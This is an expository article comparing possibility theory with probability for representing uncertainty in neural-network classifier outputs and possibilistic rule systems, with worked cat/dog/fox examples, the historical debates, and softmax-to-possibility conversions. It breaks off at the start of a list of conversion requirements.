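# Possibility theory and probability as representations of uncertainty in neural-network outputs and rule-based inference

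## What a possibility distribution says, and how it differs from a probability distribution

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty in which every outcome has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. Degree 0 means that the available information rules the outcome out, and degree 1 means that the outcome is fully consistent with that information. Several outcomes can have degree 1, whereas probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one outcome lowers the combined probability of the others. Calculations in possibility theory mostly use maxima and minima instead of the sums and products used in probability theory.

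Supporters of possibility theory recommend it for uncertainty that comes from incomplete knowledge, and some of them now apply it to neural networks. An image classifier normally produces a probability for each class. Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *П-NeSy*, convert those probabilities into possibility degrees so that a system of uncertain if-then rules can reason with them. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, train networks whose outputs directly define a possibility distribution.

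The idea is older than either use. From the 1940s on, the English economist G. L. S. Shackle described uncertainty by the "potential surprise" an event would cause, and held that an event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. Spohn (2017) points out in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* that possibility in the modern sense is 1 minus potential surprise. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, computer scientists in Toulouse, report in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that the philosophers David Lewis and L. J. Cohen reached similar structures, Lewis while working on counterfactual statements and Cohen while working on legal proof. Zadeh (1978) introduced the name "theory of possibility" in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*. He wanted to capture the information in vague statements such as "John is young". In a 1988 book, Dubois and Prade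 turned it into a general theory of uncertainty with the two measures that most later work uses, possibility and necessity.

### One photograph, two distributions

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. The network's last layer produces a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total:

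p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 have exponentials of about 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which add up to 12.28, so the output is roughly p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves p unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. A photograph with low scores for every class can therefore get the same output as one with high scores for every class.

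A possibility distribution π over the same classes might be π(cat) = 1, π(dog) = 0.7, π(fox) = 0.3. (These degrees are assumed for now; several formulas derive such degrees from a softmax vector.) They mean that nothing counts against cat, something counts against dog, and more counts against fox. The degrees sum to 2, which is allowed because π only has to be normalised, meaning that at least one outcome has degree 1. If the animal must be one of the three, information that counted against all three would contradict itself, so Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, interpret normalisation as a consistency condition.

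A possibility degree of 0.7 for dog does not mean a 70% chance of a dog. Zadeh illustrates the difference with the number of eggs that a man called Hans eats for breakfast. Hans can easily eat three eggs, so three has possibility 1, but he usually eats two, so three has probability 0.1. Eight eggs have possibility 0.2 and probability 0. A high possibility therefore does not make an outcome probable, although an impossible outcome must be improbable.

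### From outcomes to events

An event is a set of outcomes: "not a fox" is the set {cat, dog}. The possibility measure Π gives an event the highest degree among its outcomes, and the necessity measure N gives it 1 minus the possibility of its complement Aᶜ, the set of outcomes outside A:

Π(A) = max of π(u) over the outcomes u in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(Aᶜ)

An event is thus possible to the extent that its best case is possible, and certain to the extent that the information excludes everything else. For the photograph, the two distributions give these values:

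| Event | Probability P | Necessity N | Possibility Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| cat or dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| cat or fox | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| dog or fox | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

The defining axiom of a probability measure is additivity: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B have no outcome in common. A possibility measure instead satisfies the max axiom, Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)), whether or not A and B overlap. In the table, "dog or fox" has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and possibility max(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7. The difference can be much larger when many outcomes are combined. If a hundred mutually exclusive outcomes each have probability 0.01, their union has probability 1, but if each has possibility 0.1, their union still has possibility 0.1.

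Necessity follows the corresponding rule for intersections, N(A ∩ B) = min(N(A), N(B)), so one is as certain of two things together as of the less certain of them. The possibility of an intersection is not always the minimum of the two possibilities, and the necessity of a union is not always the maximum of the two necessities. For example, "cat or fox" has possibility 1 and "dog or fox" has 0.7, but their intersection, fox, has possibility 0.3 rather than 0.7. Likewise, "cat or dog" has necessity 0.7 although cat alone has 0.3 and dog alone has 0, because one can be fairly sure that an animal is a cat or a dog without being sure which.

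The probability of an event determines that of its complement, since P(Aᶜ) = 1 − P(A). Possibility lacks this self-duality. If Π(cat) = 1, Π(not cat) can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the theory needs a second number, the necessity N(A) = 1 − Π(Aᶜ), which measures how certain A is. The two numbers constrain each other. If N(A) is above 0, then Π(Aᶜ) is below 1, so the outcome with degree 1 must lie inside A and Π(A) = 1. It follows that an event with possibility below 1 has necessity 0. An event can also have possibility 1 and necessity 0, when nothing counts against it or its complement.

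With two numbers one can tell apart four states of knowledge about an event, here the event "cat":

| Knowledge about "cat" | π(cat), π(dog), π(fox) | N(cat) | Π(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| impossible | 0, 1, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| possible but not certain | 1, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| unknown | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the row marked "unknown", the information rules out fox but doesn't help choose between cat and dog, so "cat" and "not cat" both have possibility 1. In the original example, dog is also possible without being certain, but it has N = 0 and Π = 0.7, so there is some evidence against it and none that would make it certain.

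The extreme case is total ignorance, π = (1, 1, 1). Every event that contains some but not all of the classes then has necessity 0 and possibility 1, so none of these events ranks above another. People who use a single probability distribution usually represent ignorance with the uniform one, which gives each class 1/3 and therefore makes "not a fox" twice as probable as "a fox". The uniform distribution is also the correct description of a three-sided die known to be fair. Whether a person without information should reason according to (1, 1, 1) is disputed.

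### More and less specific distributions

Possibility distributions range from complete knowledge, such as (1, 0, 0), to total ignorance, depending on how much they exclude. A distribution π is at least as specific as π′ if π(u) ≤ π′(u) for every outcome u. Lower degrees mean more information, so (1, 0.4, 0.1) is more specific than (1, 0.7, 0.3). Many pairs are not comparable. For example, neither (1, 0.7, 0.3) nor (1, 0.3, 0.7) is more specific than the other, because each gives a lower degree to a different outcome.

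When the information comes as statements from people, Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, recommend the least specific distribution that fits the statements, because nothing should be excluded without a reason. The degrees for the photograph can arise this way. If somebody is certain to degree 0.7 that the animal is a cat or a dog, the constraint N(cat or dog) ≥ 0.7 limits the possibility of a fox to 0.3 and leaves the other degrees at 1, which gives (1, 1, 0.3). If the same person is also certain to degree 0.3 that it is a cat, that statement alone gives (1, 0.7, 0.7). Taking the smaller degree for each class combines the two into (1, 0.7, 0.3). Any possibility distribution on a finite set breaks down into statements like these about nested sets, each with its own degree of certainty.

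For statistical data, Dubois and Prade reverse the advice and look for the most specific distribution that still encloses the data. This matters for softmax vectors because their values are statistical.

### Degrees as a ranking, and degrees as bounds

What does the 0.7 measure? There are two common answers, and they license different calculations.

On the ordinal reading, only the order of the degrees matters, with 1 for full possibility and 0 for exclusion. The degrees (1, 0.7, 0.3) for cat, dog and fox therefore carry the same information as (1, 0.9, 0.2), and they don't justify calling dog "more than twice as possible" as fox. The scale can even be a short list of levels instead of the interval from 0 to 1. Because an event's possibility is the maximum of its outcomes' degrees, any change to the numbers that keeps their order, and keeps 0 and 1 in place, also keeps the order of possibility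 among all events. An expert who can rank possibilities but is reluctant to put numbers on them has therefore supplied enough for much of possibility theory. An event's probability is a sum, so it depends on more than the ranking of the classes. The probability vectors (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) rank the classes identically, yet "cat" is more probable than "dog or fox" under the first and less probable under the second.

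On the numerical reading the degrees are bounds on a probability. A possibility measure dominates a probability measure P when

N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A.

We only need to check the upper bound for all events, because it implies the lower bound. If P(Aᶜ) ≤ Π(Aᶜ), then P(A) = 1 − P(Aᶜ) ≥ 1 − Π(Aᶜ) = N(A). In the table for the photograph, each probability lies between the necessity and the possibility in its row, so π = (1, 0.7, 0.3) dominates the softmax output.

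Many other probability distributions also lie within those bounds, and together they form a credal set. In general a credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with what one knows. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, require it to be closed and convex, so that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. For the photograph, the bounds reduce to two conditions: the fox has probability at most 0.3, and dog and fox together have at most 0.7. The distributions that satisfy them fill a four-sided region with these corners, in the order cat, dog, fox:

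(1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7, 0)

An event's possibility is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and its necessity is the lowest. In this example, the highest probability for dog is 0.7 and the lowest for cat is 0.3. Under total ignorance, the credal set contains every probability distribution on the three classes, including the uniform one.

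At the corner (0.3, 0.7, 0), dog is the most probable class although cat has the highest possibility, so dominance alone does not preserve the ranking. In *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, Baaj and Marquis (2026) train a softmax classifier on labels in the form of possibility distributions. To preserve the ranking, they also require a class with a higher possibility to have a higher probability.

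Possibility distributions can describe only some credal sets. Because N(A) > 0 forces Π(A) = 1, the probability interval for any event must have a lower bound of 0 or an upper bound of 1. If someone knows that the probability of a cat lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a possibility distribution can only express a wider interval, such as 0.4 to 1. Dubois and Prade concede in their survey of applications that the set of distributions under a possibility measure is "arguably too many". The advantage is that the representation is very compact, because it describes the whole credal set with one number per class.

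The neuro-symbolic system of Baaj and Marquis uses both readings. It treats possibility degrees as numerical bounds when converting from softmax probabilities, then applies rules that combine the degrees with minimum and maximum, which need only their order.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance

Machine learning researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a prediction. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty due to randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty due to the learner's lack of knowledge about the true or best model. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

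Löhr and colleagues illustrate their method with ten draws from a process whose true success probability is 0.5, like a fair coin. The draws happen to give six successes, so the best-fitting value is 0.6. They grade every candidate value by its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the observed data divided by the highest probability that any candidate gives. The value 0.6 therefore gets a grade of 1. The value 0.5 gets 0.5¹⁰ / (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴), or about 0.82, so the ten draws are only weak evidence against it. Sixty successes in a hundred draws would lower its grade to about 0.13. The grades have a maximum of 1 and, unlike probabilities, need not sum to 1, so they have the form of a normalised possibility distribution over the candidate values. More data narrow the range of values with high grades but don't make the next toss of the coin any more predictable.

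A softmax vector does not represent epistemic uncertainty separately. The output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) may come from a blurred photograph of a familiar kind of animal, which well-informed people would label in about those proportions, or from a photograph of an animal unlike anything in the training data. Ni and colleagues criticize standard classifiers for giving class probabilities without indicating how far to rely on them, especially where the training data give weak support.

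Ni and colleagues assign a degree of possibility to each candidate probability vector, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). *П-NeSy* instead assigns a degree to each class, computed from the softmax output by a formula. The formula's only inputs are the three probabilities, so its result cannot show whether the training data included a thousand similar animals or none.

### Degrees of possibility and degrees of truth

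Because of Zadeh's part in its history, people often confuse possibility theory with fuzzy logic, which assigns degrees of truth to vague statements. In fuzzy logic, "this dog is large" may be true to degree 0.7 even when everybody knows the dog's height, because the word "large" has no sharp boundary. By contrast, "it is possible to degree 0.7 that the animal is a dog" expresses uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false, but the speaker does not know which.

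Degrees of truth and degrees of possibility also obey different rules. In the usual fuzzy logic, the truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts, so the truth of "large and not large" is min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3. For the photograph, "dog" has possibility 0.7 and "not dog" has possibility 1, but "dog and not dog" has possibility 0, which is not determined by the possibilities of its parts. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long controversy in artificial intelligence to confusing degrees of truth with degrees of belief, and argues that degrees of belief cannot be compositional in the way degrees of truth usually are.

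Zadeh derived degrees of possibility from degrees of fit. In his example, an age of 28 fits the word "young" to a degree of about 0.7, and a listener who learns only that John is young should take the same number as the possibility that John is 28. Spohn objects to founding a theory of uncertainty on vagueness, because more information removes ordinary uncertainty but can't settle whether Konstanz is a town or a city. His objection applies more to how Zadeh derived the degrees than to the calculus, which Shackle had already developed without using vague words. In the photograph example, the labels are sharp and a better picture could settle the question.

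## Arguments for and against possibility as a representation of uncertain knowledge

Much of the argument about possibility theory dates from the 1980s, when programmers were building expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. In 1985 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman defended probability as the right way to represent uncertainty in such systems and called the newer theories "at best unnecessary, and at worst misleading". Dubois and Prade (2013) replied to him in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, which they wrote in 1988. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a single number can express how uncertain someone is about a proposition.

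### Ignorance and the way outcomes are divided

Suppose someone knows nothing about whether a distant planet has life. If the outcomes are "life" and "no life", a uniform distribution gives life a probability of 1/2. If the outcomes are "animal life", "plant life only" and "no life", it gives life a probability of 2/3, although the person has learned nothing new about the planet. Possibility theory represents ignorance by giving every outcome a possibility of 1, so life has possibility 1 and necessity 0 under both lists of outcomes.

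Dubois and Prade give a version of the argument that doesn't need a list of alternatives. Let a be "horse number 4 wins the race" and b be "a horse with an even number wins". Someone equally ignorant about a and b might give them the same probability. But a is part of b, so this leaves no probability for the other even-numbered horses, and the person has concluded from ignorance that none of them can win. Defenders of probability answer that the person should first count the horses and then divide the probability evenly among them. Dubois and Prade reply that this works for dice, but that the builder of an expert system often doesn't know all the alternatives and has to add new ones later.

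A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, can also give up the uniform prior. If life has probability 1/2, the finer list can have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the two lists agree. The example therefore refutes the rule that ignorance always calls for a uniform distribution, but it does not refute the use of probability. However, the Bayesian now needs a reason to treat the two-way list as basic, and someone who knows nothing about the planet has none.

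Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty. Let θ be the unknown chance that a coin lands heads, and q = θ² the chance of two heads in a row. A uniform distribution over θ gives the event "θ is at most 1/2" a probability of 1/2, but a uniform distribution over q gives the same event, "q is at most 1/4", a probability of 1/4. A possibility distribution with degree 1 everywhere is the same whether one uses θ or q.

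Learning can start from total ignorance, provided that the data come with a likelihood. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, derive an update rule that multiplies the prior degree of each candidate value by its likelihood and then divides by the largest product. If every value starts at degree 1, the rule gives exactly the relative likelihoods that Löhr and colleagues computed for their ten coin tosses.

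### The Bayesian answer: a distribution over probabilities

Dubois and Prade also compare a coin that nobody has examined with one that has landed heads in exactly half of a million tosses. Heads has probability 1/2 for both, although we know almost everything relevant about the second coin and nothing about the first.

Bayesians usually reply that a second-order distribution over θ, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability, can represent how much evidence supports each estimate of 1/2. If this distribution is uniform before any tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/2 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 11/12 for the unexamined coin but only to about 0.500005 for the tested one.

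This answers the coin example well, but it brings back the choice between a uniform distribution over θ and one over q. Walley (1996) makes a related complaint in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, using the example of a football match. Someone judges that the probability of a win is at most 1/2, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. Many distributions fit these judgements. The one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread, gives each result a probability of 1/3, but the same method gives the same answer for someone with no information about the match. A second-order distribution would lead to different numbers, and Walley regards any such choice as arbitrary.

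The coin example gives possibility theory only limited support. Dubois and Prade propose to describe pure randomness by a certainty of 0.5 each for heads and tails, and ignorance by 0 for both. Belief functions, a more general kind of lower bound on probability developed by Glenn Shafer, allow both descriptions. Necessity measures allow only the second, because an event and its complement can't both have positive necessity. A possibility distribution that treats heads and tails alike must be (1, 1), for both the tested coin and the unexamined one. Possibility theory can distinguish the two coins only by assigning possibility degrees to values of θ, so it needs a second level, as the Bayesian approach does. Its advantage over the Bayesian approach is a neutral starting point on that level.

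### Conjunctions and the lottery

Another argument for possibility theory concerns what a person may accept as established. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. Somebody who accepts every proposition with a probability of at least 0.95 therefore accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. But the conjunction of these 100 propositions, that every ticket loses, has probability 0. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this lottery paradox in 1961. The probability that tickets 1 to 5 all lose is 0.95, which still meets the threshold, but adding a sixth ticket lowers it to 0.94. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

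The contradiction cannot arise if accepting a conclusion means giving it positive necessity. The necessity of a conjunction is the smaller of its two parts' necessities, so it is positive when both of them are, whereas an impossible event always has necessity 0. A program can therefore combine accepted conclusions regardless of how many there are. Dubois and Prade point out that MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing blood infections, already used this minimum rule for its degrees of belief.

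In the lottery itself, though, we avoid inconsistency by accepting nothing. No information distinguishes the tickets, so each has the same possibility of winning, and normalisation makes that degree 1. The necessity of "ticket 1 loses" is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for the other 99 tickets. "Ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 1 wins" therefore have identical degrees, although the ticket has a 99 in 100 chance of losing. An unequal distribution is no better. If ticket 100 has possibility 1 and the rest have 0.5, we accept that each of the first 99 tickets loses, and the conjunction of these beliefs forces us to accept that ticket 100 wins.

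Some probability distributions never lead to the paradox at a given threshold. Suppose a softmax output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, and we accept every event with a probability above 1/2. Every accepted event includes the cat, so any conjunction of them does too and has a probability of at least 0.6. If the output is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), then "not a cat", "not a dog" and "not a fox" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.75. Accepting all three contradicts the assumption that the animal is a cat, a dog or a fox. At this threshold, the argument applies only when the classifier gives no class a probability above 1/2.

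Walley objects that the minimum rule does not account for how independent risks add up. In his example, two unreliable witnesses report different events, and each report has credibility 1/2. If the reports are independent, one would expect less confidence in both events together than in either alone. Three other models he considers give 1/4, while possibility theory gives 1/2. For a hundred independent reports with credibility 0.99 each, the product is about 0.37, but the minimum is still 0.99. The objection has less force on an ordinal scale, where products have no meaning. It has more force when the degrees are read as numerical bounds on a probability, especially in a system that chains many rules.

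Cheeseman made a similar-sounding complaint, but it is mistaken. He argued that possibility theory assumes maximal dependence because it sets the possibility of a conjunction equal to the smaller of the two possibilities. Dubois and Prade reply that this equality holds only in special cases, when the variables don't interact. The example of the witnesses relies instead on the minimum rule for necessity, which always holds.

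### Rankings without numbers

A mechanic may know that a flat battery is a more plausible cause of a fault than a broken starter motor, without being able to say how much more plausible. Possibility theory can be used ordinally, to represent only this ranking, and Dubois and Prade connect that use with belief revision and with commonsense reasoning about rules that have exceptions. Many experts surely have knowledge of this kind, and the numbers they are pressed to give can be quite arbitrary. Walley found that Zadeh himself, when translating "likely" into degrees of possibility, gave the probability 0.8 a degree of 0.9 in one example and 0.5 in the next.

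One expert's ranking of the classes is enough to determine the possibility of every event, but combining two experts' rankings by minimum also requires a shared scale. The experts must be able to say whether one person's "barely possible" is higher or lower than the other's, which demands more than two separate rankings but less than probabilities. Suppose one expert gives cat, dog and fox the degrees (1, 0.7, 0.3) and the other gives (1, 0.5, 0.6). Taking the smaller degree for each class yields (1, 0.5, 0.3), with dog above fox. If the second expert had expressed the same ranking as (1, 0.1, 0.2), the result would be (1, 0.1, 0.2), with fox above dog.

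Some qualitative knowledge also can't be expressed by ordering possibility degrees. For example, "a win is at least as probable as a draw" compares probabilities, and it doesn't follow from a win being at least as possible as a draw. In the earlier photograph example, the credal set has a corner (0.3, 0.7, 0) where dog is the most probable class, although cat is the most possible.

### Bets that lose for certain

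The best-known argument for probability comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He assumed that, for each event, a person has one fair price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. He also assumed that a rational person avoids prices that allow a Dutch book, which is a finite combination of trades that is sure to lose them money. These assumptions imply that the prices obey the laws of probability, including additivity.

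Possibility degrees can be too high to serve as fair prices for bets. For the photograph with degrees (1, 0.7, 0.3), a person who buys one ticket on each class pays 2 and gets back 1, whatever the animal is. Necessity degrees can be too low. They are 0.3 for cat and 0 for dog and fox, so a person who sells all three tickets at those prices receives 0.3 and pays out 1.

The reply is to set two prices for each ticket. Walley treats an event's lower bound, here its necessity, as the highest price the person will pay for the ticket, and its upper bound, here its possibility, as the lowest price at which they will sell it. The three tickets for the photograph now cost at most 0.3 in total to buy and bring in at least 2 when sold. No other combination of trades is a Dutch book either, because the person cannot lose money if the animal turns out to be a cat, the outcome with degree 1. Any ticket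 they buy for a positive price is on an event with positive necessity, which must include the cat, so the ticket pays 1. Any ticket they sell on an event that includes the cat brings in at least 1, which covers the payout, and any other ticket they sell pays nothing.

This reply works only if we reject the assumption of a single price. Walley calls this assumption the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. He asks the reader to name a precise probability that the first ball drawn from an urn will be red, knowing only that the balls are coloured. He also denies that the two prices are estimates of a hidden correct probability. At prices between the two, the model leaves open whether the person buys, sells or does neither. Walley and Gert de Cooman later applied this betting interpretation to rules for conditional possibility.

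A drawback of having separate buying and selling prices is that a person in total ignorance, who buys only for nothing and sells only for 1, turns down every bet that carries both a risk of loss and a chance of gain. The gap between the two prices is usually wide for a possibility measure. Coherence is also guaranteed only for prices that come from a single distribution. Walley warns that merging separate distributions by the minimum rule can give incoherent results. The rule therefore needs its own justification in each application.

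### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability without bets or frequencies. He started from a number that measures how credible one proposition is, given another, and imposed two requirements:

1. The credibility of "b and c" depends only on the credibility of b, and on that of c once b is known.
2. The credibility of "not b" depends only on the credibility of b.

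Cox concluded that any measure of belief meeting his requirements is a probability, apart from a change of scale, if the functions involved are smooth enough. Cheeseman presented this as a proof that probability is the only reasonable measure of subjective uncertainty.

Possibility measures violate the second requirement, since the complement of an event with possibility 1 can have any degree of possibility from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade reply to Cheeseman that the requirement assumes the point in dispute, that one number is enough to describe the uncertainty about both b and "not b". A Bayesian may answer that asking whether b is true is the same as asking whether "not b" is true. This is convincing when all the evidence supports either b or "not b". But when there is no evidence, the lack of support for b doesn't imply any support for "not b".

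Taking the minimum of two credibilities satisfies the first requirement of Cox's theorem, but his original conditions exclude it because the minimum isn't smooth. Later versions of the theorem drop the smoothness condition but still require that raising either credibility always raises the result. The minimum fails this too, because min(0.3, 0.7) and min(0.3, 0.9) are both 0.3.

### Lindley's scoring argument

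In a 1982 paper, the British statistician Dennis Lindley used penalties instead of bets. A person states a number for each of several events, and once the truth is known, a scoring rule assigns a penalty to each number. Lindley added up the penalties and called a set of numbers inadmissible if some other set would give a lower total whatever happened.

A simple rule, the one de Finetti used, charges the squared distance from the truth: (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. We can apply it to the three classes of the photograph:

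| The animal is a | Penalty for possibilities (1, 0.7, 0.3) | Penalty for probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| dog | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| fox | 1.98 | 1.26 |

The probabilities do better in every row, so the possibility degrees are inadmissible under this rule.

Lindley's result covers a wide class of scoring rules. Write f₁(x) for the penalty if the event happens, f₀(x) for the penalty if it doesn't, and a prime for the derivative. An admissible number x must become a probability under the transformation

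P(x) = f₀′(x) / (f₀′(x) − f₁′(x))

For the squared penalty, P(x) = 2x / (2x + 2(1 − x)) = x, so the numbers must be probabilities. Other scoring rules allow other scales, such as odds. But no increasing change of scale turns the photograph's possibility degrees into probabilities. Since "cat" and "cat or dog" both have possibility 1, additivity would force dog's 0.7 to become 0, the same value as an impossible event. Lindley concluded that possibility measures and belief functions are both inadmissible. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) went further and challenged supporters of the alternatives to name anything that probability could not do better. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) restates the argument in terms of accuracy and extends it to several non-classical logics.

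Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, tried to soften the conclusion. They replaced the maximum with the operation min(xᵖ + yᵖ, 1)^(1/p), which gives admissible measures under certain conditions and approaches the maximum as p grows. For 0.7 and 0.3, it gives 1 at p = 1, about 0.76 at p = 2 and about 0.70 at p = 5. Possibility measures are then limits of admissible measures. However, the proofs require either that the degrees add up to at most 1 or that they all stay below 1 (by some margin, if there are infinitely many). A normalised distribution meets neither condition unless it rules out all outcomes but one, and they accept that the maximum itself remains inadmissible. Their other finding weakens Lindley's argument more. With some ways of combining penalties other than addition, there are admissible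 measures that no change of scale can turn into probabilities.

A more basic reply is that Lindley scored one number per event. The possibility of an event is only an upper bound on its probability, so it can be expected to make a poor estimate. The Dutch book argument also assumes one number per event, and the two arguments are closely related. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recall de Finetti's proof that bets and squared penalties lead to the same notion of coherence, and extend it to other scoring rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues have since studied how to elicit sets of probabilities with strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person with a definite probability does best, on average, by stating it.

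Modern accuracy arguments rely on a similar property. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, lists among their premises that when expected accuracy is calculated with a probability function, no other set of degrees may score higher than that function. This condition protects only degrees that are already probabilities, and someone who uses possibility degrees may reasonably ask why it shouldn't protect theirs too.

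### The objection that credal sets express more

The arguments from ignorance and betting support imprecise probabilities in general, and possibility theory only as a special case. Even someone who accepts two numbers per event needs a further reason to choose N and Π. A credal set containing every distribution on the outcomes also gives life on the planet a range from 0 to 1, however finely one divides the list. It also avoids Dutch books if the lowest and highest probabilities serve as buying and selling prices for bets.

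Walley uses the football match to show how much the special case leaves out. The three judgements describe a triangular credal set with the following corners, in the order win, draw, loss:

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)

A win thus has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. The most specific possibility distribution that encloses this set and keeps the order of the three results is (1, 2/3, 1/3). It widens the range for a win to between 1/3 and 1, and the range for a draw to between 0 and 2/3. It also admits the probability distribution (1/3, 2/3, 0), in which a draw is twice as probable as a win, which the person had ruled out. Walley's proposal is even more general than upper and lower probabilities. It assigns buying and selling prices to all uncertain rewards, because bounds on the probabilities of events alone do not determine the bounds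 on expected values.

The case for possibility distributions over these richer models is mainly practical. With ten classes, a possibility distribution needs ten degrees, whereas separate bounds on every event would require numbers for 1,022 events. Walley's method solves an optimisation problem for each conclusion, which he concedes can become impracticable when there are many judgements. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif also give a theoretical reason, using the order of specificity to define when an update loses or invents information. Credal sets can be ordered by inclusion, but this order does not compare them outcome by outcome.

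### From degrees to decisions

Someone who must act can't always decline to bet. For example, a cat flap with a camera must either open or stay shut when an animal appears. Opening has utility 1 for the owner's cat, 0.2 for a dog and 0 for a fox. Staying shut has utility 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, in the same order. The possibility degrees for the three animals are again (1, 0.7, 0.3).

The owner can decide by converting the degrees into probabilities and maximising expected utility. The differences between successive degrees give weights of 0.3 to {cat}, 0.4 to {cat, dog} and 0.3 to {cat, dog, fox}. Dividing each weight equally among the members of its set gives cat 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, dog 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and fox 0.1. Philippe Smets named this the pignistic transformation, after the Latin word for a wager. The expected utilities are 0.66 for opening the flap and 0.63 for keeping it shut, so the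 owner opens it.

The equal division brings back the problem of the planet. Total ignorance becomes 1/2 each for two outcomes and 1/3 each for three. If two of the three outcomes include life, someone who sells a ticket on life at 1/2 under the first list and buys it back at 2/3 under the second loses 1/6 for certain. Supporters of the conversion can avoid this by fixing the list of outcomes before any bets, much as the Bayesian did. Dubois and Prade distinguish between representing knowledge and making decisions, and grant that maximum entropy may be useful for decisions. On this view, uniform probabilities are acceptable as a last step, as long as the system keeps a record of the knowledge it had before the conversion.

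If the degrees are only a ranking, sums and averages have no meaning. Dubois and Prade proposed two rules for this case in the 1990s. For an action d with utility u(d, s) in outcome s, they are

pessimistic utility = minimum over s of max(1 − π(s), u(d, s))

optimistic utility = maximum over s of min(π(s), u(d, s))

The pessimistic value is high if every outcome is either hardly possible or good, while the optimistic value is high if at least one outcome is both possible and good.

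| Action | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the flap | 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| keep it shut | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The pessimistic owner keeps the flap shut because of the dog, and the optimistic one opens it. Both rules compare degrees of possibility with utilities, so they need a common scale for the two, which is a strong assumption about a person who can only give rankings. An action's value can also stay the same when one of its outcomes improves. If opening the flap to a fox had utility 0.7 instead of 0, the pessimistic value of opening it would still be 0.3. Under total ignorance, an action's pessimistic value depends only on its worst outcome, and its optimistic value only on its best.

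When the degrees are numerical bounds, one can instead use the whole credal set. Schervish and colleagues compare three rules for doing this. Gamma-maximin picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Over the distributions that fit the degrees for cat, dog and fox, the lowest expected utility is 0.38 for opening the flap and 0.5 for keeping it shut, so the flap stays shut. E-admissibility retains every action that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and maximality discards an action only if some other action is better under all of them. Opening the flap is better if the animal is certain to be a cat, and keeping it shut is better under (0.3, 0.7, 0), so these two rules retain both actions and the owner needs some further reason to choose.

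## Converting softmax probabilities into possibility degrees

A neural classifier's softmax probabilities must be converted into possibility degrees before a system of possibilistic rules can use them. Several formulas do this, and their results differ considerably. For the output p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, the antipignistic transformation gives the degrees (1, 0.7, 0.3) from the earlier examples. The most specific transformation gives (1, 0.4, 0.1), and dividing each probability by the largest one gives about (1, 0.5, 0.17).

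### What a conversion should satisfy

Levray, in *Interval-based possibility theory*, attributes to Dubois and Prade the three requirements by which most authors judge a conversion:

1. Dominance: P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A, which also ensures N(A) ≤ P(A).
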